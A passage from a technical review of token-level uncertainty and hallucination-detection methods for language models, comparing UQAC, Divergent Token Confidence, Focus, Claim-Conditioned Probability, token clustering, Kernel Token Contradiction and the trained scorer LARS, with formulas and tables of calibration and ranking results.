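UQAC's score depends on both the probabilities of the selected tokens and their number. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Probability Is Not Enough* by keeping the tokens that UQAC had selected but replacing their probabilities. In one version, they replaced each probability with the mean token probability of the whole response. In the other, they used a single constant for all of a model's responses to a given set of problems, so the score depended only on how many tokens UQAC had selected.

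On the Qwen2.5 models used for this test, replacing the real probabilities with the response's own mean gave a much lower ECE, and replacing them with the shared constant generally lowered it too. Both substitutions should have made UQAC worse if it worked because it found the tokens whose probabilities matter. In a larger experiment with eight models and four sets of maths problems, the average ECE was 0.308 for UQAC and 0.236 with the response's mean. Substituting the mean helped in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and problem set, and the four exceptions all involved Qwen3 models.

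The number of selected tokens alone can turn an overconfident score into a moderate one, whatever the tokens are. Suppose the mean token probability is 0.97, which is far too confident if half the answers are wrong. Raising it to the power of the number of selected tokens gives 0.54 for twenty tokens and 0.30 for forty.

The real probabilities produce more extreme scores. If nineteen of the twenty selected tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.2, the product is 0.17. If all twenty have 0.99, it is 0.82. Substituting the mean of 0.97 would give both responses a score of 0.54. This is better for calibration if the low-probability token did not affect the result, but it discards useful information if that token was the mistake.

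Li and colleagues' calibration test also favours moderate scores. It used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as the UQAC experiments did, so a constant confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. Because of this balancing, the figures also don't carry over directly to normal use. Gemma3-27B solved 89% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. If answers with a confidence of 0.5 are right half the time in the balanced set, about 89% of them would be right in the original mix.

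The substitution test measured calibration, not ranking, so it doesn't show that the selected probabilities are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues published no AUROC for the shared constant. In the larger experiment, the mean substitution had an average AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.616 for UQAC. But the mean token probability has an AUROC of 0.727 by itself, so raising it to the power of UQAC's count made the ranking worse. This suggests that the number of tokens in the attention chain is little help in judging whether the answer is right.

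The test also covers only the version of UQAC that uses the whole chain, which was the worst calibrated of the three versions on both maths sets in the original experiments. Substitution might help the ten-token version less, because limiting the chain to ten tokens already prevents the most extreme products.

### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

If a count can calibrate a score, it makes sense to count something more closely connected with errors. Li and colleagues' own method, Divergent Token Confidence, has a second model read the finished response and predict each next token. It compares the two models' predictions at every position using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For predictions $P$ and $Q$, with $H$ for entropy, this is

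$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}.$$

The divergence between the predictions, measured in bits, is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no candidates in common. A token counts as divergent if this value exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set for each model family using 100 training problems.

The simpler version of the score starts at 0.95 and loses 0.09 for each divergent token, down to a minimum of 0.05 at ten tokens. Three divergent tokens give a confidence of 0.68. The other version raises the response's mean token probability to the power of the count plus four. These are the averages over the eight models and four problem sets:

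| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.393 | 0.738 |
| Mean token probability | 0.424 | 0.727 |
| UQAC, whole chain | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| UQAC with mean substituted | 0.236 | 0.667 |
| Divergent-token count | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| Count combined with mean probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |

The method in the last row uses nearly the same formula as the mean-substituted UQAC but counts different tokens. Its AUROC is 0.141 higher and its ECE 0.104 lower. The added four in the exponent accounts for some of the difference in ECE but can't explain the better ranking. The choice of tokens therefore matters, and disagreement between models is a better criterion than attention from the answer.

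Responses with more divergent tokens were less accurate, even after adjusting for length. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, accuracy fell from at least 97% when there were no divergent tokens to below 30% when there were eleven or more. When the count was divided by the length of the reasoning, accuracy still fell from at least 97% in the tenth of responses with the lowest values to around 50% in the tenth with the highest.

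Token probabilities remain useful for ranking, especially on hard problems. On the two easier problem sets, the count of divergent tokens alone had average AUROCs of 0.819 and 0.786, compared with 0.685 and 0.709 for the length-normalised score. On the two hardest, both from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the length-normalised score did better, with 0.748 and 0.809 against 0.691 and 0.718. One likely reason is that the count-based score stops falling at ten divergent tokens, so if most attempts at a hard problem contain more than ten, they all get the same confidence. Combining the count with the mean probability beat the length-normalised score on all four sets.

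Divergent Token Confidence selects tokens without measuring their relevance. Two models' predictions may differ on a turn of phrase as easily as on a step in a proof, and the method counts each difference the same. The method also requires running a second model over the whole response, although a model of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters was enough in these experiments.

The count can work even without the original model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Li and colleagues compared two small Qwen2.5 models with each other to score responses from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. On four sets of competition problems, the count had an average ECE of 0.115 and an AUROC of 0.735.

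DeepSeek's own stated confidence was much better at ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.837, but its ECE was 0.402. Asking for it also lowered the model's accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5%. Li and colleagues used the selected tokens to adjust the stated confidence, raising it to the power of the divergent-token count plus four. This corrected its scale, reducing the ECE to 0.067, but left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.839.

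## Scoring entities and claims inside longer texts

A biography of a few paragraphs can contain dozens of facts, most of them usually true. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided each one into about 120 short units, such as a name, a date or a linking word, and 15% of the units were false. A single score for a whole text like this is of little use. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has an 85% chance of being right, there is only a 4% chance that all of them are right. Rejecting every biography with an error would therefore reject nearly all of them, along with their true claims. A single score also doesn't show which claims to check.

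In a longer text, a token's relevance depends on the claim being scored. A trivia question determines which word of the answer matters, but a biography has no single key word. For example, the year of birth is the most important token in the claim about someone's birth but irrelevant to the claim about their prizes. Each entity or claim therefore needs its own score, computed from its own tokens.

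Single tokens are too small to judge as true or false. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual answers in four languages, gives the example of a wrong price, $1,699, which the model writes as the four tokens "$", "1", "," and "699". Calling the dollar sign or the comma false would be arbitrary, since both could appear in the right price. Researchers therefore score either entities, which averaged 1.63 words in the biographies, or claims, which are usually longer.

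A large language model can list the claims in a text, but this can take as much computation as writing the text. The MUCH program instead starts a new claim at each function word or punctuation mark (or run of them), which takes only 0.2% of the time it takes to generate the text. Its claims are sentence fragments, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores for full statements.

### Focus: keywords, inherited doubt and corrected probabilities

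Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, modelled their method, Focus, on how people check facts. A language tool called spaCy marks the named entities in a text, such as people, places and dates, and all other nouns. Only these keywords count towards the score of a sentence or passage, so Focus is a form of hard selection. Each token starts with the score

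$$h_i=-\ln p_i+2^{H_i},$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy, in bits, of the candidates at that position. The paper calls the second term entropy, but raising 2 to that power turns it into a count of equally likely candidates. With 32 such candidates, the surprisal is 3.5 and the second term is 32. The number of alternatives can therefore matter far more than the probability of the written word.

Focus then passes doubt from earlier keywords to later ones. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a biography falsely states twice that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The second "2012" has a much higher probability than the first, because the model can copy it from the earlier sentence. This is the problem that Liu and colleagues found with the repeated name of an iron compound. Focus corrects for it by adding a penalty to each keyword:

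$$\hat h_i=h_i+\gamma\sum_{j<i}a_{ij}\,\hat h_j.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention from keyword $i$ to the earlier keyword $j$, rescaled so that the values for each keyword sum to 1. Yeh and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9, following the original paper. Suppose a repeated date scores 1.1 by itself. If 80% of its attention goes to a doubtful first mention that scores 5, and the rest to a keyword that scores 1.5, its final score is 4.97.

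The formula makes later keywords look more doubtful even when every earlier keyword has a probability of 1. A keyword with that probability still has a starting score of 1, because $2^0=1$. If all the keywords in a text have a probability of 1 and each attends only to the one before it, their scores are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, rising towards 10.

Focus also corrects the token probabilities. After "Caquatto was born in", a model might continue with "West Chester", "Coral Springs" or "1992", so the correct year has a low probability partly because some of the probability goes to places. Focus inserts the entity's type, here a date, before the entity so that most of the probability goes to dates. It then multiplies each candidate's probability by a measure of the word's rarity and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a rare name has a probability of 0.2 and a rarity of 8, and the only other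 candidate is a common word with a probability of 0.8 and a rarity of 2, both end up at 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, using probabilities from 22 other models. They report that Focus did best on every measure, ahead of a method that compares the text with further samples. Using a second model makes Focus applicable to any text, but the second model's probabilities don't directly measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Focus also needs attention weights, which fast implementations such as Flash-Attention do not make available, so Dentan and colleagues left it out of their tests.

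### Claim-Conditioned Probability

Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), introduced in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024), is designed to isolate uncertainty about whether a claim is true. After "She was born in", a model may divide probability between a place and a year, which is uncertainty about which claim to make, or between "Burma" and "Myanmar", which is uncertainty about wording. Only uncertainty about which country it was suggests that the claim may be false.

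CCP separates these by examining the ten most probable words at each position. It puts each candidate in place of the written word and has an entailment model compare the result with the original. If the new version implies the original, the candidate counts as the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a rival fact. If the result is neutral, the candidate belongs to a different kind of claim, and CCP ignores it. With invented probabilities, the calculation for "She was born in Burma" looks like this:

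| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "Burma" | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burma | 0.24 | implies it | same meaning |
| Myanmar | 0.12 | implies it | same meaning |
| Thailand | 0.04 | contradicts it | rival fact |
| 1931 | 0.40 | neutral | ignored |
| a (as in "a village") | 0.20 | neutral | ignored |

The corrected probability is the share of the same meaning among the candidates that remain:

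$$c_i=\frac{\sum_{\text{same}}P_k}{\sum_{\text{same}}P_k+\sum_{\text{rival}}P_k}=\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.04}=0.90.$$

The correction lowers the surprisal of "Burma" from 1.43 to 0.11. If "Thailand" had a probability of 0.24 and "1931" only 0.20, the corrected probability would be 0.60 and the corrected surprisal 0.51. The model's probability for "Burma" is 0.24 in both cases, so its plain surprisal is 1.43 in both.

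TokenSAR and similar relevance-weighting methods change a token's share of the score, $w_i$, but leave its surprisal unchanged at 1.43. CCP instead changes the token's probability, $p_i$. The two steps are independent, so a developer could in principle apply relevance weights to CCP's corrected values.

The corrected value $c_i$ is never lower than $p_i$, because the numerator always includes the written word and the denominator can't exceed 1. CCP can therefore reduce unwarranted doubt about a true claim, but it can't detect a false one that the model wrote with high confidence.

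To score a claim, CCP multiplies the corrected probabilities of its words and subtracts the product from 1. Function words on a standard list always count as 1 and have no effect on the score. In the experiments, GPT-4 split each biography into claims and matched them to words in the text. This failed for about 5% of Vicuna-13b's claims.

### How well CCP finds false claims

Fadeeva and colleagues had four models write English biographies of 100 famous people. FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia, provided the labels. The AUROCs for individual claims were:

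| Model | Summed surprisal | Best of three other scores | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Jais-13b | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

CCP led for every model, though an AUROC of 0.66 is still too low to rely on. The labels are also noisy, as FactScore agreed with people on only 77% of claims. On 100 Vicuna claims that people labelled, CCP reached 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the next-best uncertainty score and 0.72 for FactScore. That sample is too small to establish that CCP beats FactScore, which has access to Wikipedia. In other languages, CCP's lead over the best alternative was 0.05 for Jais in Arabic and for a Russian model, but only 0.01 for a Chinese model and for GPT-4 in Arabic.

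In an experiment with Vicuna, CCP's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.63 when it treated function words like any other word, so exempting them accounts for about half of its lead over summed surprisal. Exempting the same words from summed surprisal didn't help, and its AUROC was 0.59 with the exemption and 0.60 without it. These differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that function words did little to make summed surprisal less accurate, and that the exemption may mainly keep unreliable entailment judgments about words like "of" from affecting CCP.

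CCP's advantage also depends on scoring claims separately. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* compares methods on twelve tasks with one score per answer. CCP's mean PRR was 0.332, behind summed surprisal at 0.357, the length-normalised score at 0.385 and Focus at 0.392. On a set of medical questions, CCP and summed surprisal both scored close to zero, while the length-normalised score reached 0.397. Answer length is a likely cause, because CCP and summed surprisal both multiply probabilities over every word.

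Fadeeva and colleagues found that CCP added 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller entailment model that worked just as well. These figures exclude the time spent finding the claims, and CCP was much slower in later tests.

### Doing the same without an entailment model

CCP runs the entailment model for up to ten candidates per word. Two methods from 2026 replace these comparisons with tables prepared in advance.

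*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, March 2026) groups tokens by meaning, using the vectors that represent them inside the language model. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a standard clustering program can sort the vocabulary into 16,000 groups, one of which contains "TV", "television" and "televis". The clustering takes between 48 seconds and 34 minutes and is done once per model. At each position in a text, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the written token's group and of any token that matches the start of the text from that point, such as "tele" where the text reads "television". It then multiplies the totals, leaving out function words as CCP does.

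Cao and colleagues tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. These are averages over all 18 combinations:

| Score | AUROC | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSAR | 0.740 | 17% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 337% |
| Sequence probability | 0.781 | |
| CCP | 0.802 | 136% |
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0.809 | 2.8% |

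The clustering method beat CCP in 16 of the 18 combinations and cut the extra time by 98%. However, it corrects only for differences in wording. In the Burma example, it could merge "Burma" with "Myanmar" and get 0.36, but "1931" would still count against the claim. This hardly matters for a trivia question, which already determines whether the answer is a place or a year. It matters much more in a biography, but Cao and colleagues tested only short answers.

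The groups also don't depend on context. Cao and colleagues kept numerals out of the clustering because different numbers can have similar vectors. Related names could pose the same problem. If two cities are competing answers, merging their names would hide the uncertainty that the score should detect.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse et al., August 2026) looks for contradictory facts instead of synonyms. It takes the 24 most probable tokens at a position and looks up the words that most often appear next to each one in Wikipedia. Tokens that share neighbours, such as "699" and "499", can replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so it treats them as compatible.

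The method combines these pairwise judgments with the token probabilities in a matrix and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. The result is high when the probability is spread over tokens that contradict each other. With the recommended settings and two tokens at a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 0.69 if all 24 candidates contradict one another, 0.05 if none do, and 0.08 if only the two likely tokens contradict each other. The score therefore depends heavily on the 22 candidates to which the model gave almost no probability. This is harmless in a price, where most candidates are other numbers, but elsewhere the score could be low even when the likely tokens contradict each other.

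The Wikipedia test is also crude. On a scale where 1 means fully compatible, pairs of synonyms averaged a correctly high 0.86 and pairs of months a correctly low 0.24. But pairs of different animals averaged 0.83, so the method can barely distinguish them from synonyms.

The main test used 698 human-labelled answers from 16 models, in English, French, German and Spanish. A second test used 4,673 MUCH answers labelled by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each figure below is the best across the settings that Dentan and colleagues tried. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged up to the point where the score has found a fifth of all false claims.

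| Score | Extra time | AUROC, human labels | AUROC, automatic labels | Precision, human labels | Precision, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 3% | 0.661 | 0.732 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Token entropy | 3% | 0.673 | 0.737 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| TokenSAR | 6–16% | 0.677 | 0.750 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Kernel Token Contradiction | 6% | 0.680 | 0.752 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| CCP | 40–163% | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

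CCP has the highest AUROC on both sets. Kernel Token Contradiction comes close with a fraction of the computation and doesn't need a graphics processor. Its main advantage is higher precision on the human-labelled set, 0.78 against 0.69, which matters when false alarms must be rare. On the larger set, the two methods have similar precision. Dentan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the automatic labels, and they may be right. But they also chose Kernel Token Contradiction's settings on the human-labelled set, so some of its lead there may come from tuning.

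Plain token entropy also does nearly as well as CCP, with an AUROC within 0.02 of CCP's on the human-labelled answers. It needs no Wikipedia table or entailment model.

### True names are often improbable

All these methods assume that once the right words are in view, low probability is a sign of error. The biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled, a dataset called HalluEntity, provide a direct test. Seventeen models read ChatGPT's text and supplied the token probabilities. With Llama3-8B, the results were:

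| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| TokenSAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Precision is the share of flagged entities that are false, and recall is the share of false entities that are flagged. Both are measured at the threshold that best balances them. Since 15% of entities are false, flagging every entity would give a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1. CCP gets the same result, and surprisal does little better. Even with Focus, 62% of the flagged entities are true.

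The choice of model made little difference. Surprisal scored between 0.54 and 0.62 across all 17 models, and larger versions of the same model were rarely better. The test may have been unfair to CCP, because Yeh and colleagues gave the entailment model the preceding context, while the original method gives it only the earlier words of the same claim. Fadeeva and colleagues had found that using the whole preceding part of the sentence lowered CCP's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59, because the entailment model then classified too many candidates as having the same meaning.

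False information is concentrated in content words, with error rates of 31% for words in proper names and 36% for numbers, compared with 12% for prepositions. Focus gives a score of zero to everything except its keywords, and Yeh and colleagues labelled neutral words such as "he" and "on" as true. Some of its AUROC must therefore come from separating nouns from function words rather than from identifying which nouns are false, so its success is only limited evidence for putting more weight on content words.

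That effect alone can be large. Suppose 60% of entities are function words, of which 3% are false, and 40% are content words, of which 33% are false. A score based only on word type, without any probabilities, would have an AUROC of 0.78. These proportions are invented, and the match with the result for Focus is a coincidence, but the experiment should have included a baseline of this kind.

Focus's errors support the same conclusion. It missed few false names but flagged many true ones, including "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*. Yeh and colleagues conclude that surprisal and entropy separate false names from true ones poorly. A true name can be improbable simply because it is rare.

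TokenSAR had the opposite problem and missed many false names. In one biography, deleting "Santa" or "Cruz" from the second mention of Santa Cruz barely changed the meaning of the sentence, so both words got little weight. This weakness with redundant words follows from TokenSAR's formula.

A word's position in the sentence also distorts the scores. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence belonged to false entities, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprisal tends to be higher near the start, because a model has more ways to begin a sentence than to finish it. By passing uncertainty forward from earlier words, Focus caught more of the errors near the end, but it also raised more false alarms there. Both results would follow if its scores simply rise from one keyword to the next, as the formula implies.

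If a relevance-weighted score puts nearly all its weight on names and leaves the token probabilities unchanged, it partly measures how obscure the names are. A correct biography of a little-known footballer could then score worse than a false one that mentions many famous clubs. The score therefore needs some way to compare a name with the alternatives, which Focus attempts with type hints and CCP with rival facts.

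Yeh and colleagues suggest adjusting the scores for more properties of language that predict errors, as Focus already does for word type. They also suggest using the model's internal states as well as its token probabilities, since the probabilities of true and false names overlap too much for any reweighting to separate them.

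## Learning the scoring function from labelled answers

The methods described so far combine relevance and probability into a score by a rule fixed in advance. Even CSL, which uses labelled answers to choose its attention heads, computes its score as a weighted sum. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small model to learn the rule from answers marked right or wrong. They published the final version of their method, Learnable Response Scoring (LARS), in 2025. All six MARS authors worked on the paper, so its criticism of hand-made weights applies to their own earlier work.

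### What a weighted sum leaves out

In one of their examples, a model replies that the tallest building in the world "might be Burj Khalifa". Both "might" and the name can have high probabilities, yet the hedge suggests that the model is unsure. A weighted sum can't express this, because it scores the hedge by how predictable the word was, when it should reflect the fact that the model hedged. If "might" has a probability of 0.9, its surprisal is only 0.11, and putting more weight on it will usually make the answer look safer. If it has a probability of 0.05, its surprisal is 3.0, and more weight makes the answer look more doubtful.

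The same probability can also indicate different accuracy for different kinds of answer. When Yaldiz and colleagues gave TriviaQA questions to Llama-2-7b-chat, it was about as accurate on dates as on people's names but gave the dates higher probabilities. Tokenisation may explain part of the gap, since Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time and the first digits of a recent year are easy to guess.

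Weights that sum to 1 can't correct for this bias when the date or name is the whole answer. Suppose dates typically get a probability of 0.9 and names 0.7, and the model is right 70% of the time on both. If each answer is a single token, that token has a weight of 1 under any such scheme, so the names look more doubtful than the dates. Correcting this would require a rule that treats 0.9 on a date the same as 0.7 on a name.

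### How LARS turns an answer into a score

LARS starts from RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that analyses text instead of generating it. The input is the question and then the answer, with each answer token followed by its probability. RoBERTa represents every token as a vector of 768 numbers, so LARS has to convert each probability into a vector of the same length.

To do this, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ bands, usually eight, with boundaries that put an equal share of the training answers' token probabilities in each band. Each band then gets its own block of positions in the vector. For a probability in band $r$, the $j$-th number in a vector of length $d$ is

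$$v_j=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } (r-1)\frac{d}{k}<j\le r\frac{d}{k},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the constant $c$ brings the vector to about the size of RoBERTa's own token vectors. With eight bands, a probability in the fifth band fills positions 385 to 480 and leaves the rest at zero.

Because the bands hold equal numbers of tokens, they are narrow where probabilities are common. If half of the tokens in the training answers have a probability above 0.98, four of the eight bands lie above 0.98. LARS can then distinguish 0.985 from 0.999 but may treat 0.2 and 0.4 alike. The blocks don't overlap, so the encoding doesn't show that band seven is closer to band eight than to band one, and the model has to learn the order from the training answers. Eight bands generally worked best. With more, the model can overfit the training data, and with fewer it can miss real differences.

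A final layer reduces RoBERTa's output to a single number $o$, which should be higher for right answers. Training adjusts RoBERTa and this layer, but not the probability vectors, to reduce the loss

$$-g\ln\sigma(o)-(1-g)\ln\big(1-\sigma(o)\big).$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\sigma(o)=1/(1+e^{-o})$ converts the output $o$ into a probability that the answer is right. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

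For the training data, each language model gave six answers to each of about 13,000 questions from TriviaQA, about as many from Natural Questions, and some 8,000 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GPT-3.5 marked the answers against the reference answers, and its marks matched a human grader's 96% of the time. For one language model and one set of 13,000 questions, marking took about 30 hours on an A100 graphics processor and training LARS took four hours. Yaldiz and colleagues usually trained a separate LARS model for each combination of language model and dataset.

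LARS generalises relevance weighting, because its input includes the question, the words and the approximate probabilities, and it could learn to imitate a weighted sum. But it outputs only a score. With MARS, a developer can see how much weight each phrase got, whereas in LARS the effect of one token's probability can depend on every other word, so no token has a fixed weight. Yaldiz and colleagues acknowledge this loss of transparency. LARS also limits the length of the answer, because RoBERTa accepts about 500 tokens and each answer token takes up two places. An answer of more than about 250 tokens won't fit. Adding the probability vector to the token's own vector would halve the space the answer takes up, but it lowered performance.

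### Results with matching training data

On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7b, the AUROC for a single answer rose from 0.697 with the length-normalised score to 0.851 with LARS, while MARS and TokenSAR both reached about 0.75. These are the average AUROCs for five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, length-normalised | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.599 |
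| Single answer, LARS | 0.846 | 0.788 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.798 | 0.728 | 0.577 |
| Semantic entropy, LARS | 0.851 | 0.782 | 0.686 |

For single answers, LARS beat the length-normalised score by at least 0.10 in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Each figure comes from a single run, but gains of this size are unlikely to be noise. LARS with one answer also did better than ordinary semantic entropy with five samples. With LARS, drawing more samples hardly helps on trivia and makes the ranking worse on maths.

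The length-normalised score needs no labels, so a fairer comparison for LARS is another method that learns from the same labels. SAPLMA, a classifier that predicts correctness from the language model's hidden state, averaged 0.735 on TriviaQA, against 0.846 for LARS. But SAPLMA may be a weak baseline. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on TriviaQA answers from similar, though not identical, models and reached about 0.9, but they graded the answers differently.

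LARS beat the best hand-made scoring function on TriviaQA after training on up to 6,000 labelled answers from 1,000 of the 13,000 questions, and it kept improving as the training set grew.

The labels can even come from a model that has no reference answers. A LARS model trained on Llama-3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.837 when Llama-3-70B marked them and 0.809 when Llama-3-8B marked its own. Both are below the 0.872 LARS reached with the usual labels, but well above the AUROCs of the markers' own judgments, 0.746 and 0.635 respectively. LARS has the advantage of taking the token probabilities as input, and some of the markers' mistakes probably cancel out over thousands of answers.

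MARS and TokenSAR rely on language tools that may not exist for every language, whereas LARS needs only labelled answers. Yaldiz and colleagues machine-translated TriviaQA and trained a new LARS model for each language, using answers from Llama-3-8B. Replacing the length-normalised score with LARS raised the AUROC for single answers from 0.714 to 0.831 in Turkish, from 0.727 to 0.843 in German, and from 0.704 to 0.852 in Spanish. The English gain was similar, from 0.748 to 0.872. These results don't show that a LARS model trained in English would work in Turkish.

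### How much comes from reading the answer

To find out what LARS learns, Yaldiz and colleagues retrained it without parts of its input. The figures are for single TriviaQA answers from Llama-2-7b:

| Input | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 0.721 | 0.372 |
| Question and answer text only | 0.750 | 0.581 |
| Answer text and probabilities | 0.832 | 0.720 |
| Everything | 0.851 | 0.760 |

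The text-only version ranks answers as well as MARS does, though it uses no probabilities from Llama-2. It may have learned which subjects Llama-2 gets wrong or what an evasive answer looks like, and RoBERTa itself may encode some of the facts.

Probabilities alone did little better than the length-normalised score on AUROC (0.721 against 0.697) and worse on PRR (0.372 against 0.481). *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a similar result. On TriviaQA, decision trees that used only log-probabilities classified 76% to 77% of answers correctly, compared with 76% for a simple threshold. A more flexible formula for combining probabilities seems to gain little unless it also accounts for which words they belong to.

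The LARS experiment may understate the value of probabilities, though, because its probability-only version was a much simpler network than RoBERTa. When Yaldiz and colleagues also gave such a network a summary of the text, its AUROC was only 0.666.

Leaving out the question lowered the AUROC by 0.019, which is surprisingly little if relevance to the question matters as much as assumed in MARS. But the prompt was for one-sentence answers, which often repeat much of the question.

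If text alone reaches 0.750, LARS might be better described as a classifier that predicts from the text whether an answer is correct than as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Yaldiz and colleagues distinguish it from error detectors that fine-tune a very large model and rely on that model's knowledge. They argue that LARS uses the answering model's probabilities rather than factual knowledge of its own, and that the text-only version does much worse. Their finding that RoBERTa-large did no better than RoBERTa-base gives this some support, since the larger model is almost three times the size and presumably contains more factual knowledge. However, they didn't tune RoBERTa-large, and the larger version of BERT, an older model of the same type, did improve on the smaller one.

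In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, several of the same researchers say that an uncertainty method should give reliable answers a low score and rely on the model's internals, probabilities or outputs, not on outside sources such as the internet. LARS fits this broad definition, and so does its text-only version, because the answer is one of the model's outputs. The definition therefore can't separate measuring uncertainty from judging the text.

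The ablation suggests that LARS predicts correctness and uses the model's uncertainty as one of two main kinds of evidence. This helps someone who only wants to catch errors because LARS, unlike a weighted average of surprisals, can learn to rate an answer as probably wrong even if every token in it is likely. But the patterns it learns from the text may hold only for questions like those in the training data.

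### New questions and new models

Yaldiz and colleagues tested LARS on WebQA after training it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For single answers, it averaged 0.703, against 0.632 for the length-normalised score. It beat every hand-made scoring function for all five models, but its lead over the length-normalised score was about half as large as on the datasets it was trained on.

Switching between the two trivia sets shows the loss from mismatched training more directly, because the test stays the same. On TriviaQA, LARS averaged 0.847 across four models when trained on TriviaQA and 0.790 when trained on Natural Questions. The best hand-made scoring function for each model averaged 0.746. More than half of LARS's lead therefore depended on labels from the same dataset, even though both sets contain short factual questions.

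Changing the language model mattered less. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.823 when LARS was trained on one language model's answers and tested on another's. LARS still beat the best hand-made function in all 20 pairings. This is useful for a developer who replaces one model with another, but it doesn't show that LARS has learned a general sign of uncertainty. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise hard questions would transfer too.

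The advantage largely disappears when LARS trains on trivia and then scores maths. These are the AUROCs for single answers to GSM8K problems:

| Model | TokenSAR | LARS trained on trivia | LARS trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.579 | 0.603 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.706 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.738 |
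| **Mean** | **0.626** | **0.626** | **0.742** |

Yaldiz and colleagues write that LARS still beats the other scoring functions for every model except Llama-3-8b, but in these results it is also slightly behind TokenSAR for Gemma-7b and Llama-2-13b. Their appendix gives the Gemma figure as 0.676 instead of 0.576, with the same PRR of 0.114. A PRR that low fits 0.576 much better, so 0.676 is probably a misprint.

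They explain that trivia answers are mostly names, while maths answers are numbers. The probability bands may add to the problem. If the tokens in worked solutions are more predictable than those in trivia answers, most will fall into the top few bands, and LARS will lose the differences between their probabilities.

A threshold chosen for LARS on trivia questions could catch far more or far fewer errors on maths questions than intended, even if the model was trained on both. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tested a LARS model trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and GSM8K together. It chose thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers on one dataset, applied them to another, and averaged the gap between the target and actual shares over all targets. With GPT-4o-mini, moving thresholds from TriviaQA to GSM8K gave an average gap of 0.395 for LARS and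 0.069 for the length-normalised score. When the thresholds came from other GSM8K questions, the gaps were 0.025 and 0.018 respectively.

### Later trained scorers

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces LeMUQ, which extends LARS to models that answer questions about an image with the help of a retrieved Wikipedia passage. For example, if a model replies "Canary Islands" when asked where the bird in a photo is common, LeMUQ recomputes the probabilities of those words without the image, without the passage, and without either. If the probabilities hardly change when the image is missing, the model may not have used it. Each answer token is then followed by four probability vectors instead of one, and the rest works as in LARS.

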